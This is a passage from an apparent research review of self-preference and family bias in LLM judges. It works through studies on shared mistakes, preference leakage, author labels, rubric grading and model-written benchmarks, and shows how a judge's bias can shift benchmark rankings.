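*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* provides stronger evidence against familiarity as the explanation. In its experiment with story elements, software could identify about half the time which model had made a selection, so the models had distinctive tastes. Yet, as described earlier, average self-preference nearly vanished after adjustments. This is good evidence that familiar choices alone aren't enough to cause self-preference, but we can infer little from it about familiar wording.

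### Shared mistakes

A judge without an answer key is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, so it should also favor other models that make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). The models answered 8,707 exam-style questions in their own words, and the judges marked each answer right or wrong without a key. The models and judges also took a multiple-choice version, which the researchers used to measure their accuracy and identify the mistakes they shared.

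Two good models will often agree simply because both are right. The researchers' similarity measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of five-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and they would choose the same wrong option on another 1%, so they would agree on 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

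All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama had done better than the smaller Qwen on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to 41%.

Much of the 0.84 correlation could reflect accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, generally lower for larger judges. Models that make the same mistakes may also write alike, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of shared mistakes from that of familiar wording. But wording probably matters less when a judge only marks exam answers right or wrong.

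A judge that is mistaken about an answer helps only the models that make the same mistake. This differs from the uncertainty that Roytburg and colleagues consider responsible for most measured self-preference, because a judge that is guessing helps any model that is wrong. Using a competitor's model as the judge may not avoid shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so a strong outside judge may share many errors with the model it is judging.

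### Models trained on the judge's answers

Developers often train a model on answers from another model, and the student can pick up the teacher's habits. Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own students (*Preference Leakage*, 2025). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged the students against each other.

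The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other does, its average is 50%, and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students. A score near zero doesn't prove that either judge is fair, since GPT-4o and Llama could both favor the same student.

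Li and colleagues also varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students:

| Who wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's company and series | 8.9% |
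| A model from the judge's company but another series | 2.8% |

The bias was nearly as strong when the training data came from one of the judge's students, so it can extend to models that never trained on the judge's own output. It was much weaker when the data came from another model made by the same company. Part of that drop may be because the judges in that comparison, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were worse at telling answers apart.

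The score also depended on how the student learned. Training it to imitate the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% score, while training it on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers gave 5.2%. Showing an untrained student four of the teacher's answers in its prompt gave −2.7%. When the researchers mixed the teacher's answers with other data, the score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no safe threshold. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and other questions with definite answers, and higher on writing and programming.

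The teacher models could not reliably recognize their students' work, with accuracy between 29.8% and 53.2%, no better than guessing. Yet a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students' text therefore carried traces of their teachers. The judges may have responded to those traces even though they could not identify the author, which fits familiarity better than self-recognition.

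*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, found no such effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged two student models trained on data that Claude had partly written. Claude's share of the data was larger in the full training set than in a 1,000-example set. If Claude favored students that had learned from it, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's when the students were trained on the full set. No measure of quality showed this rise in both students. The comparison is a weaker test than swapping teachers because it would miss any favoritism that the first 1,000 examples had already produced.

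### Model families

Awuni and colleagues examined whether familiar wording could explain the family preference in their experiment. They collected 9,312 verdicts and never showed a judge its own answers. Llama gained 3.4 percentage points and Gemma gained 8.4 when judged by a model from their own family, in addition to the gains for Qwen and Yi described earlier. The average gain was 6.7 points.

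These figures may understate the preference. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge changed its choice when the researchers reversed the order of the answers. They counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in them. The average gain in the remaining comparisons was 21.1 points, but this is not a corrected estimate because consistent judges such as Qwen account for more of them.

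The judges could predict answers from their own model family much more easily than other answers. Their average log-probabilities correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the same family and 4 for the others. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated family effect fell by 61% but remained statistically significant.

This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. A shared training method, for example, could make relatives' answers both more predictable and more appealing. Adding a variable to this type of statistical model can also change the other estimates even if it explains nothing about them. Awuni and colleagues say that a direct test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. They also found that overall similarity in meaning and style did not predict the judges' choices,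 but their measure did not capture individual habits such as using lists or hedging.

Models also favor their own output when they judge image captions. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score all 54,000 captions. The researchers adjusted for each judge's leniency and use of the scale, then compared how different judges scored the same model's captions. All 12 models favored themselves, whether or not they saw human-written captions for reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a perfect score to its own caption that described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture.

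Models built on Alibaba's Qwen language models also tended to favor each other. After the adjustment, nine of the 12 scores that four such models gave one another were above average, and only one other possible group of four had more. LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, favored two successors that reused parts of its training data. Family preference can therefore extend to models from different companies, because a developer can build on another company's model or data. Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, but could not explain it because the companies do not disclose enough about their models.

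The results show the direction of the bias more reliably than its size. The adjusted scores measure how unusual a judge's rating is compared with other judges' ratings, so one extreme rating can change another judge's result. Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference rose from 0.49 to 0.93 when the researchers removed LLaVA-1.5, which had given Qwen's captions very low marks.

Not all judges favor models from their own family, as the Llama and Mistral judges in *Play Favorites* showed. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) looked at whether judges favor models that generate text the same way they do. Most language models write one token after another, while diffusion models refine many tokens at once. Two of the study's six judges gave lower marks to answers from their own type of model, so a shared method is apparently not enough to make a judge favor an answer.

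### The name on the answer

A judge may also respond to an author's name or label, regardless of the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* had ten judges score the same story selections under two labels, one attributing the selection to the judge itself and the other to another language model. All ten gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. The label had this effect even when it was false.

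The actual author made almost no difference in this test, partly because the researchers had paired selections that the judge scored about equally without labels. This pairing removed most differences that depended on the real author. In a second experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

When judges see real model names, the models' reputations can also affect scores. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the text. Even Gemini judged its own work harshly when it was correctly labeled, and it raised its scores by as much as 21 percentage points when a text was labeled as Claude's.

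A 2026 experiment changed only the author's name on otherwise identical Python code. Three open models had to decide whether to accept the code immediately or take time to test it first, and each program came in a correct and a faulty version. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more cautious when it saw any author's name than when it saw none. It was least cautious with the names of OpenAI models and most cautious with those of Google's Gemma models. With the Gemma names, gpt-oss-120b switched from accepting to testing in 34 of its 126 decisions.

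Qwen3.6-27B, by contrast, was least willing to accept code labeled as Qwen's and most willing to accept code labeled as Anthropic's when the instructions were in English. The gap between its own family and other models it knew was 5.6 percentage points in English but nearly disappeared in Polish and Chinese. An invented name made Qwen about 8 points more likely to accept the code in English and 2 points less likely in Polish. The three models ranked the names differently, and none consistently favored models from its own country. The experiment used only 63 pairs of programs, with the models' reasoning turned off, so it is better evidence that names matter than of how much they matter in normal use.

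A filename can affect a judge's score. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that judges slightly preferred, overall, texts whose filenames suggested a human author over those whose filenames suggested a language model. The filename's effect on a particular text was often larger, but it varied so much that it could hide the overall preference.

### What hiding the name or rewording the answer would change

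Hiding the author's name removes the effects of labels and reputations, but a judge may still recognize its own answer, prefer familiar wording or miss mistakes it would also make. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested the effect of hiding names by having eight recent models rank their own and one another's medical answers. Hiding the names didn't reduce self-preference. On 200 questions, the judges placed their own answers 1.24 positions higher than outside judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 positions higher when names were shown. Over all 620 questions, with names hidden, the difference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

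Rewording an answer should make it harder for a judge to recognize as its own and reduce the advantage of familiar wording. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing two words with synonyms made judges worse at recognizing their own answers, especially the more capable judges. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the style of the answers and the judge's later training both affected self-preference.

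Li and colleagues had a separate model reword answers from the students of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama without changing the meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, neutralizing the style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. For the Llama and Gemini pair, the same changes cut it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. A separate test used human verdicts to measure how much more often a GPT-4 judge wrongly favored its students than it wrongly favored their rivals. Paraphrasing did not reduce that gap, which went from 17.8 to 18.7.

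Rewording answers may work unevenly because the model that rewords them has its own style. If it is related to the judge, it could make every answer more familiar to the judge, and if it is related to one of the competing models, it could leave that model's answers almost unchanged. Rewording also leaves any visible author label in place. Even an accurate paraphrase keeps the mistakes in an answer, so a judge that would make the same mistakes will probably accept it.

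## Judges inside published benchmarks

Most of the experiments so far asked a judge which of two answers was better. Published benchmarks usually give the judge more information, such as a reference answer, a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, or the files that an AI agent produced. This should reduce self-preference, and it often does, but some large effects remain.

### Rubrics that software can check

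Pombal, Rei and Martins studied rubric grading in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from April 2026. Twelve models answered the questions in three benchmarks, and each then graded all the answers one criterion at a time. Software can check every criterion in two of the benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas. For LiveCodeBench's programming problems, the judges had to say whether each program passed each test.

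The study's main measure looks only at criteria that an answer really fails:

undeserved pass rate = failed criteria that the judge marks as met ÷ all failed criteria,

self-preference ratio = the judge's undeserved pass rate for its own answers ÷ its average rate for unrelated models' answers.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The family ratio is calculated the same way, but with answers from other models in the judge's family instead of the judge's own. The table shows some of the results, including several from the third benchmark, HealthBench, which has medical questions.

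| Benchmark | Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |
| HealthBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 |
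| HealthBench | Llama 4 Scout | 25.0% | 31.1% | 0.80 |
| HealthBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but by this measure it was also the most biased. Its own programs failed 337 tests, and it wrongly judged 128 of them as passed. It was also far more lenient toward GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model and the only other model from GPT-5's family in the study, than toward unrelated models, with a family ratio of 11.91.

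The twentyfold figure exaggerates GPT-5's favoritism, because a strong model's failures are harder to spot. Even a majority vote of five judges from five developers, with GPT-5 casting only one vote, passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. A fairer comparison uses only tests that both models failed. By that measure, GPT-5 passed its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. These ratios are also less certain than they look, because LiveCodeBench has about 32 tests per problem, so a few misjudged programs could account for many of the 128 errors. The published confidence interval for the main ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is too narrow because it treats the tests as independent.

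Much of the remaining effect may come from shared mistakes. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient toward GPT-5's failures (a ratio of 8.95) than toward its own (5.97). This fits shared mistakes better than a preference for its own text.

A large ratio can also mean a small change in score. The 128 undeserved passes would add about 2.3 percentage points to the share of tests that GPT-5 passes, while GPT-5's judging errors would add about 0.4 points to an unrelated model's share. These figures ignore the opposite error, failing a program that should have passed. The net advantage of about two points could change the order of two models with close scores, but GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best unrelated model, by about nine points (94% to 85%).

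The effects on IFEval were smaller. All but one of the judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 had failed just 32 criteria, so its ratio of 1.47 had a confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53. Pombal and colleagues also had the open models judge IFEval answers in pairs, and self-preference was much stronger than with rubrics. Scoring each answer separately on a numerical scale reduced self-preference about as much as using a rubric, so most of the reduction may come from not showing the judge's answer next to another model's.

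### Medical rubrics and the Llama reversal

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Software can't check whether an answer explains a risk clearly, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, as the reference.

Both Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models, and each graded the other's answers about as harshly as its own. Neither leaving Llama's vote out of the reference nor comparing Llama only with models of similar quality changed this much. But on LiveCodeBench, both judges favored their own answers.

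The study also measured the effect on HealthBench scores in points out of 100, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was overall. Llama 4 Scout gained 2.6 points by judging itself, even though its ratio was below 1, because a weak model has more failures for a judge to overlook. Scout passed a smaller share of its own failures, but it had so many that its undeserved passes came to 6,330, compared with an average of about 5,530 for unrelated models. The ratio is therefore better for measuring favoritism, and the points for measuring the effect on a ranking.

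GPT-5 gained 4.6 points by judging itself. Some of that gain may reflect real quality that the reference missed, because the two Claude judges also scored GPT-5 higher than the reference did, by 1.0 and 1.9 points. The gain would not have affected first place, since GPT-5 was already 8.2 points ahead of the next model, GPT-oss-120B. Its own verdicts widened that lead to about 14 points. The models ranked third to sixth were within 3.4 points of each other, so a 4.6-point bias could easily have reordered them.

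Weak judges distorted the results far more. Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher than the reference did, and scored GPT-5 12.5 points lower. Its scores for the two models were therefore almost equal, although GPT-5 led by 23.5 points in the reference scores.

On HealthBench, judges were also slightly more likely to favor themselves on criteria that penalize a fault than on criteria that reward something good. Self-preference was stronger for conversations about emergency referrals and global health, where judging its own answer roughly doubled a judge's extra odds of giving an undeserved verdict. The estimate for communication was larger still but very imprecise. The length of the criterion made no clear difference.

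### Grading against reference answers

A reference answer seems to leave a judge little to decide, but small models can still favor themselves when they have one. *Composition, Not Conversation*, the September 2026 study of questions about images, had eleven open models grade 158,400 conversations against reference answers written by people. This produced an 11-by-11 table of scores, with a row for each judge and a column for each model. The researchers then removed the effects of quality and leniency from each score:

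residual = score − model's average across judges − judge's average across models + overall average.

Suppose a judge gives its own model 60%, that model averages 50% across all judges, the judge gives models 55% on average, and the overall average is 48%. The residual is then 60 − 50 − 55 + 48 = 3 points.

The gains varied widely around the 2.6-point average. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gained 12.9 points, while Ministral 3 8B gained only 0.5. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average falls to about 1.6. The choice of judge affected scores much more than self-preference did, since the most lenient judge scored the models 32 points higher on average than the strictest.

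The benchmark's published scores for the open models come from a majority vote of all eleven judges. In a sample of 400 conversations, the vote agreed with people 96% of the time. Voting should remove most of the advantage a model gets from judging itself. It may not remove a preference for models of the same family, because eight of the eleven judges are Qwen models and could outvote the other three. Most of a preference shared by those eight would not show up in the residuals.

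The study also tested two proprietary models, which graded their own answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 86.2%, more than 13 points above the best open model, so a bias of a few points would not have changed its rank. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 69.3%, between two Qwen models with 65.6% and 69.7%, so even a small bias could have changed its rank by a place or two.

Stronger judges with reference answers show little sign of self-preference. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash regraded five models using the same rubrics and reference answers. After an adjustment for leniency, GPT-5.6 Terra scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 0.80 points lower than expected. Claude Opus 5 scored itself 0.44 points lower than expected but gave Claude Fable 5 a score 1.09 points higher, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored a newer Gemini model 0.38 points higher.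 With only four comparisons, a typical bias of half a point could easily go unnoticed, but one as large as GPT-5's on HealthBench probably could not.

*FullFront* (2025), a benchmark for building web pages, found no self-preference when it used human scores as the standard. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored its own pages 0.38 points higher than people did, but it also scored GPT-5's pages 0.37 points too high and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.39 points too high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored all three models' pages 0.83 to 0.86 points lower than people did. Either judge would therefore compare the three models fairly, even though its absolute scores would be misleading.

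### When a biased judge changes the ranking

K-Bench, an August 2026 test built from scientists' requests to an AI service, has no reference answers or criteria written for each task. Many of its 178 tasks came with data files, and the judges opened the files each model produced before scoring its work. Brueckner and colleagues withheld the models' names from the judges, as well as the cost of each run, which could have revealed the developer.

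The double difference for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, mentioned earlier, comes from four averages. It gave itself 7.90 and the other models 5.06, while the other two judges gave it 8.10 and the other models 6.09:

(7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09) = 0.83.

For xAI's grok-4.5, the same calculation gives (7.26 − 6.11) − (6.80 − 5.76) = 0.11. The 0.42-point gap between first and second place depended on who was judging:

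| Judge | gpt-5.6-sol | claude-opus-5 | gpt-5.6-sol's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 7.90 | 6.40 | +1.50 |
| qwen3.8-max | 8.20 | 8.29 | −0.09 |
| grok-4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 | −0.14 |

Brueckner and colleagues point out that 0.83 is about twice the 0.42-point lead. But gpt-5.6-sol was only one of three judges, so an advantage of 0.83 in its own scores would add only 0.28 to the average. To see why first place changed, one has to look at the two leading models alone:

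published lead = lead according to the other judges + w × D,

where w is the judge's share of the panel and D is the double difference between the two models. The other judges put gpt-5.6-sol about 0.12 points behind claude-opus-5, while gpt-5.6-sol put itself 1.50 points ahead, so D is 1.62. The published lead is therefore −0.12 + 1.62 ÷ 3 = 0.42.

D is larger than 0.83 because gpt-5.6-sol scored claude-opus-5 especially harshly, 1.82 points lower than the other judges did, while scoring itself 0.21 points lower than they did. The 0.83 figure probably understates how much it favored itself over its closest competitors, because its average strictness includes models near the bottom of the scale, where there was less room to take points away. Compared with the four stronger models from other companies, it favored itself by about 1.3 points and the related model gpt-5.6-luna by 1.1. It ranked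 gpt-5.6-luna second, while both other judges ranked that model fourth.

The ranking also depends on how the judges' verdicts are combined. By majority vote, claude-opus-5 fully satisfied the request in 75% of runs and gpt-5.6-sol in 71%. When all three judges had to agree, the figures fell to 23% and 56%, because one negative verdict from gpt-5.6-sol, itself a judge, was then enough to fail a claude-opus-5 run.

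gpt-5.6-sol's assessment of claude-opus-5 may have been correct. The judges disagreed most about scientific accuracy, which is hard to assess, and no human expert scored the runs. But the data do show that OpenAI's model came first only because OpenAI's model was on the panel. K-Dense, which built K-Bench, had no part in making any of the nine models, so this kind of home advantage can appear even in a third-party benchmark.

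A large double difference won't change the order if the better model is far enough ahead. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to judge agents that explain the inner workings of neural networks. On one measure, the GPT judge gave the GPT agent 0.73 and the Gemini agent 0.85, while the Gemini judge gave them 0.67 and 0.90. The double difference is (0.73 − 0.85) − (0.67 − 0.90) = 0.11, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1, but both judges scored the Gemini agent higher. On a second measure, the judges ranked different agents first, but neither ranked its own model first. The GPT judge put the Gemini agent ahead of the Claude agent by 0.01, and the Gemini judge put the Claude agent ahead by 0.01.

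*Re-Search* (2026) scores models in a questioning game about research papers. Each of three judges rated its own model family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did. All three still ranked GPT-5.4 first, and the Qwen judge ranked its own family last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked second or third, depending on the judge.

Self-preference can also cancel out when every contestant is a judge. The eight models in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* ranked their own medical answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Averaged over eight judges, a bias of that size moves a model by only 0.15 positions, and its rivals get similar help from their own rankings. Claude Opus 5 had an average rank of 1.89 and the next model 3.37, so self-preference did not decide first place. But GPT-5.6 Sol (4.30) and Claude Sonnet 5 (4.39) were only 0.09 positions apart, which is less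 than the 0.15 positions a model gains from average self-preference, so their order could depend on which of them favors itself more.

Small benchmarks often can't show whether a judge model favors itself. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 was the judge and ranked itself first among seven models. Judge models from Google and Alibaba produced nearly the same ranking, and GPT-5.4 graded its own answers no more leniently than the other models' answers. The researchers still concluded that they had too little data to confirm or rule out self-preference.

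### Which judges do developers choose?

OpenAI's HealthBench limits the judge's freedom by fixing the criteria in advance. Brueckner and colleagues note that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. A 2026 edition, HealthBench Professional, uses the same method on real conversations with clinicians. OpenAI released the original benchmark with its own GPT-4.1 as the grader and a set of physicians' verdicts for checking graders. Pombal and colleagues used this set to check five other judges, which scored between 0.61 and 0.68 on a measure where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.64, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, so it showed self-preference without unusually good medical judgment.

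The 4.6 points that GPT-5 gave itself don't measure the bias in OpenAI's own HealthBench results, because the study didn't test GPT-4.1, the grader OpenAI used. Another OpenAI judge, GPT-oss-120B, scored GPT-5 about 2 points lower than the reference did. So a grader from the same company doesn't always raise a model's score, although the physicians' criteria don't guarantee fairness either.

Google DeepMind chose judges from three companies for FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's long answers stay faithful to a document it is given. In the January 2025 edition, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored every answer, and the final score was the average of their scores. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) found that, on average, the judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher than other models' answers. This gap isn't adjusted for quality, so better answers could explain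 some of it.

Even if all of it were self-preference, the effect on a model's final score would be only about one point, because each judge had a third of the vote. The margin of error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was 1.9 points either way. Much of the effect would also cancel out, because all the models tested came from the same three companies as the judges. A model from a fourth company would be at a slight disadvantage because the panel would have no judge from that company.

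The choice of judge also matters for reasons other than self-preference. On one set of prompts, Gemini gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 87.3, Claude itself gave it 86.7 and GPT-4o gave it 71.7. If a benchmark with only one judge switched to another between editions, a model's score could change by much more than the reported self-preference.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compared the political even-handedness of six models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main judge. The models answered 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints, and the judge graded whether they had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Two competitors scored higher than both Claude models, which rules out a bias large enough to guarantee Claude first place but not a smaller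 one.

Anthropic also had two other models grade a subsample of the requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed 85% of the time. The models' agreement is good evidence that the rubric is clear, but weaker evidence that the judge is impartial. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of pairs, which is more than the five-point gap between their scores, and whether this matters depends on which models' answers those pairs contain.

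The two graders' overall even-handedness scores for the models had a correlation of 0.86. This is also a weak test of favoritism, because Llama 4 was so far behind that the correlation could be high even if the graders disagreed about the order of the leaders. Comparing the gap between Claude's and GPT-5's scores under each grader would be more informative, though it would only show the two graders' combined favoritism. For a related measure, how often models mention opposing views, Anthropic adjusted the threshold for Claude's verdicts to match GPT-5's as closely as possible, so some of the agreement on that measure results from the adjustment.

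The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* covers 250 prompts regraded by GPT-5. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about the even-handedness of Llama 4, which is not related to either grader. According to the appendix, GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one response sounded neutral but did not do what the user asked, and some in which one side got a clearly better argument. Claude marked both kinds down. The choice of judge changed what the test measured, and it could have changed a competitor's score without any self-preference.

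Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models for behavior such as deception, relies even more on language models. An auditor model holds a simulated conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. The Decoder reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best overall in Anthropic's 2025 pilot of 14 models and 111 scenarios. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

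The grading has since become less dependent on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new comparisons between models. According to online notes titled *Petri*, the transcripts in the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview were each scored by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic averaged the scores. If Claude Opus 4.6 scored Mythos Preview too highly, averaging would cut the effect on the result to a third. The current public version, *Inspect Petri*, which Meridian Labs develops with the UK AI Security Institute's red team, uses a single judge model, so anyone comparing developers with it has to choose which developer's model to use as the judge.

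Adding judges can't correct for bias introduced before grading. The auditors in the Mythos Preview assessment were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and an auditor devises much of the test as it runs. If either put less pressure on models from its own family, the comparison would be unfair even if all three judges scored the transcripts accurately.

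## Does it matter who writes the questions?

Petri's auditor models make up a test as they go. Models now also write many ordinary test questions, because questions from human experts are slow and expensive to produce. To find out whether models do better on questions they wrote themselves, researchers have several models each write a test and then have every model take all the tests. Two of these studies found that models had a clear advantage on their own tests, while three others found little or none.

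### Two studies in which authors gained

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the effect of writing a test from the effect of judging it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages in each of four languages (Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish), and all three models translated every passage into English. A scoring program unrelated to the three models rated the translations, and the researchers converted the ratings into ranks, with 1 as the best. Their measure of bias is

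bias = model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests.

A negative number means the model does better on its own test. For example, when Gemini both wrote the passages and judged the translations, its average rank was 1.222. On the other two models' tests, its average ranks were 1.509 and 1.457, which average 1.483. Gemini's bias was therefore −0.261, or about a quarter of a place.

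| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the passages | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judged translations of human-written passages | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote the passages and judged the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When the models did both the writing and the judging, each ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. For all three models, the bias from doing both was larger than the bias from writing alone, which shows that judging adds to the advantage of writing. But only Claude's results suggest that writing also adds to the advantage of judging, because for Gemini and GPT the bias from doing both was smaller than the bias from judging alone. The comparison with judging alone is also loose, since that experiment used different passages.

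The advantage from writing seems to depend on the model's proficiency in the language. About 22% of Gemini's passages in Bemba and Aymara broke down into repetition, in one case of the same word dozens of times in a row, and Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at turning its own broken passages into clean English. The bias from writing was smaller in each model's most varied passages than in its most repetitive ones. It fell from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and it disappeared for Claude.

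The bias also nearly disappeared when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara (+0.02 for Gemini, +0.05 for GPT and −0.08 for Claude). In a separate test, each model wrote chatbot prompts and judged the replies. Xu and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero, which is true of Gemini and Claude but not of GPT-4.1. Its bias was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba (−0.22). GPT-4.1 also judged the replies, so its bias may have nothing to do with the prompts it wrote.

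Translations and chatbot replies have no single right answer, so one might expect authors to gain nothing on questions that do. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, found otherwise. Seven models wrote multiple tests of mathematics and language understanding, including the answer keys, and the researchers compared the results with those on human-written tests:

bias = (model's score ÷ average score) on its own test − (model's score ÷ average score) on the human-written test.

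The average bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. So a model that matched the average on the human-written mathematics test would score about 10% above the average on the mathematics test it wrote itself. Some of the models had probably seen the human-written tests in training, which distorts their individual results. These distortions cancel out in the average bias because the same seven models were also the comparison group.

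Yuan and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time:

| What came from the model being tested | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Most of the advantage came from the answer key. If a model puts a wrong answer in the key, it will probably give the same wrong answer on the test and get credit for it, while a rival that answers correctly will not. The wording and choice of questions clearly mattered much less, although the three effects overlap and so add up to more than the total advantage.

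### Three studies that found little or no advantage

In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), models wrote nearly 17,000 questions about computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and a panel of models answered them. The researchers first removed questions that were ambiguous or whose answer key seemed wrong. Of the eight model families in the English computer science test, most did slightly better on their own family's questions than on the rest, but Qwen3 did 3.1 points worse and Claude 9.1 points worse.

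As the researchers warn, a family can do badly on its own questions simply because it wrote hard ones. The study also gives the whole panel's average score on each author's questions, which makes it possible to calculate a rough double difference:

| Family | Family's score on its own questions minus its score on the others | Panel's score on the same questions minus its score on the others | Double difference |
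|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3 | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
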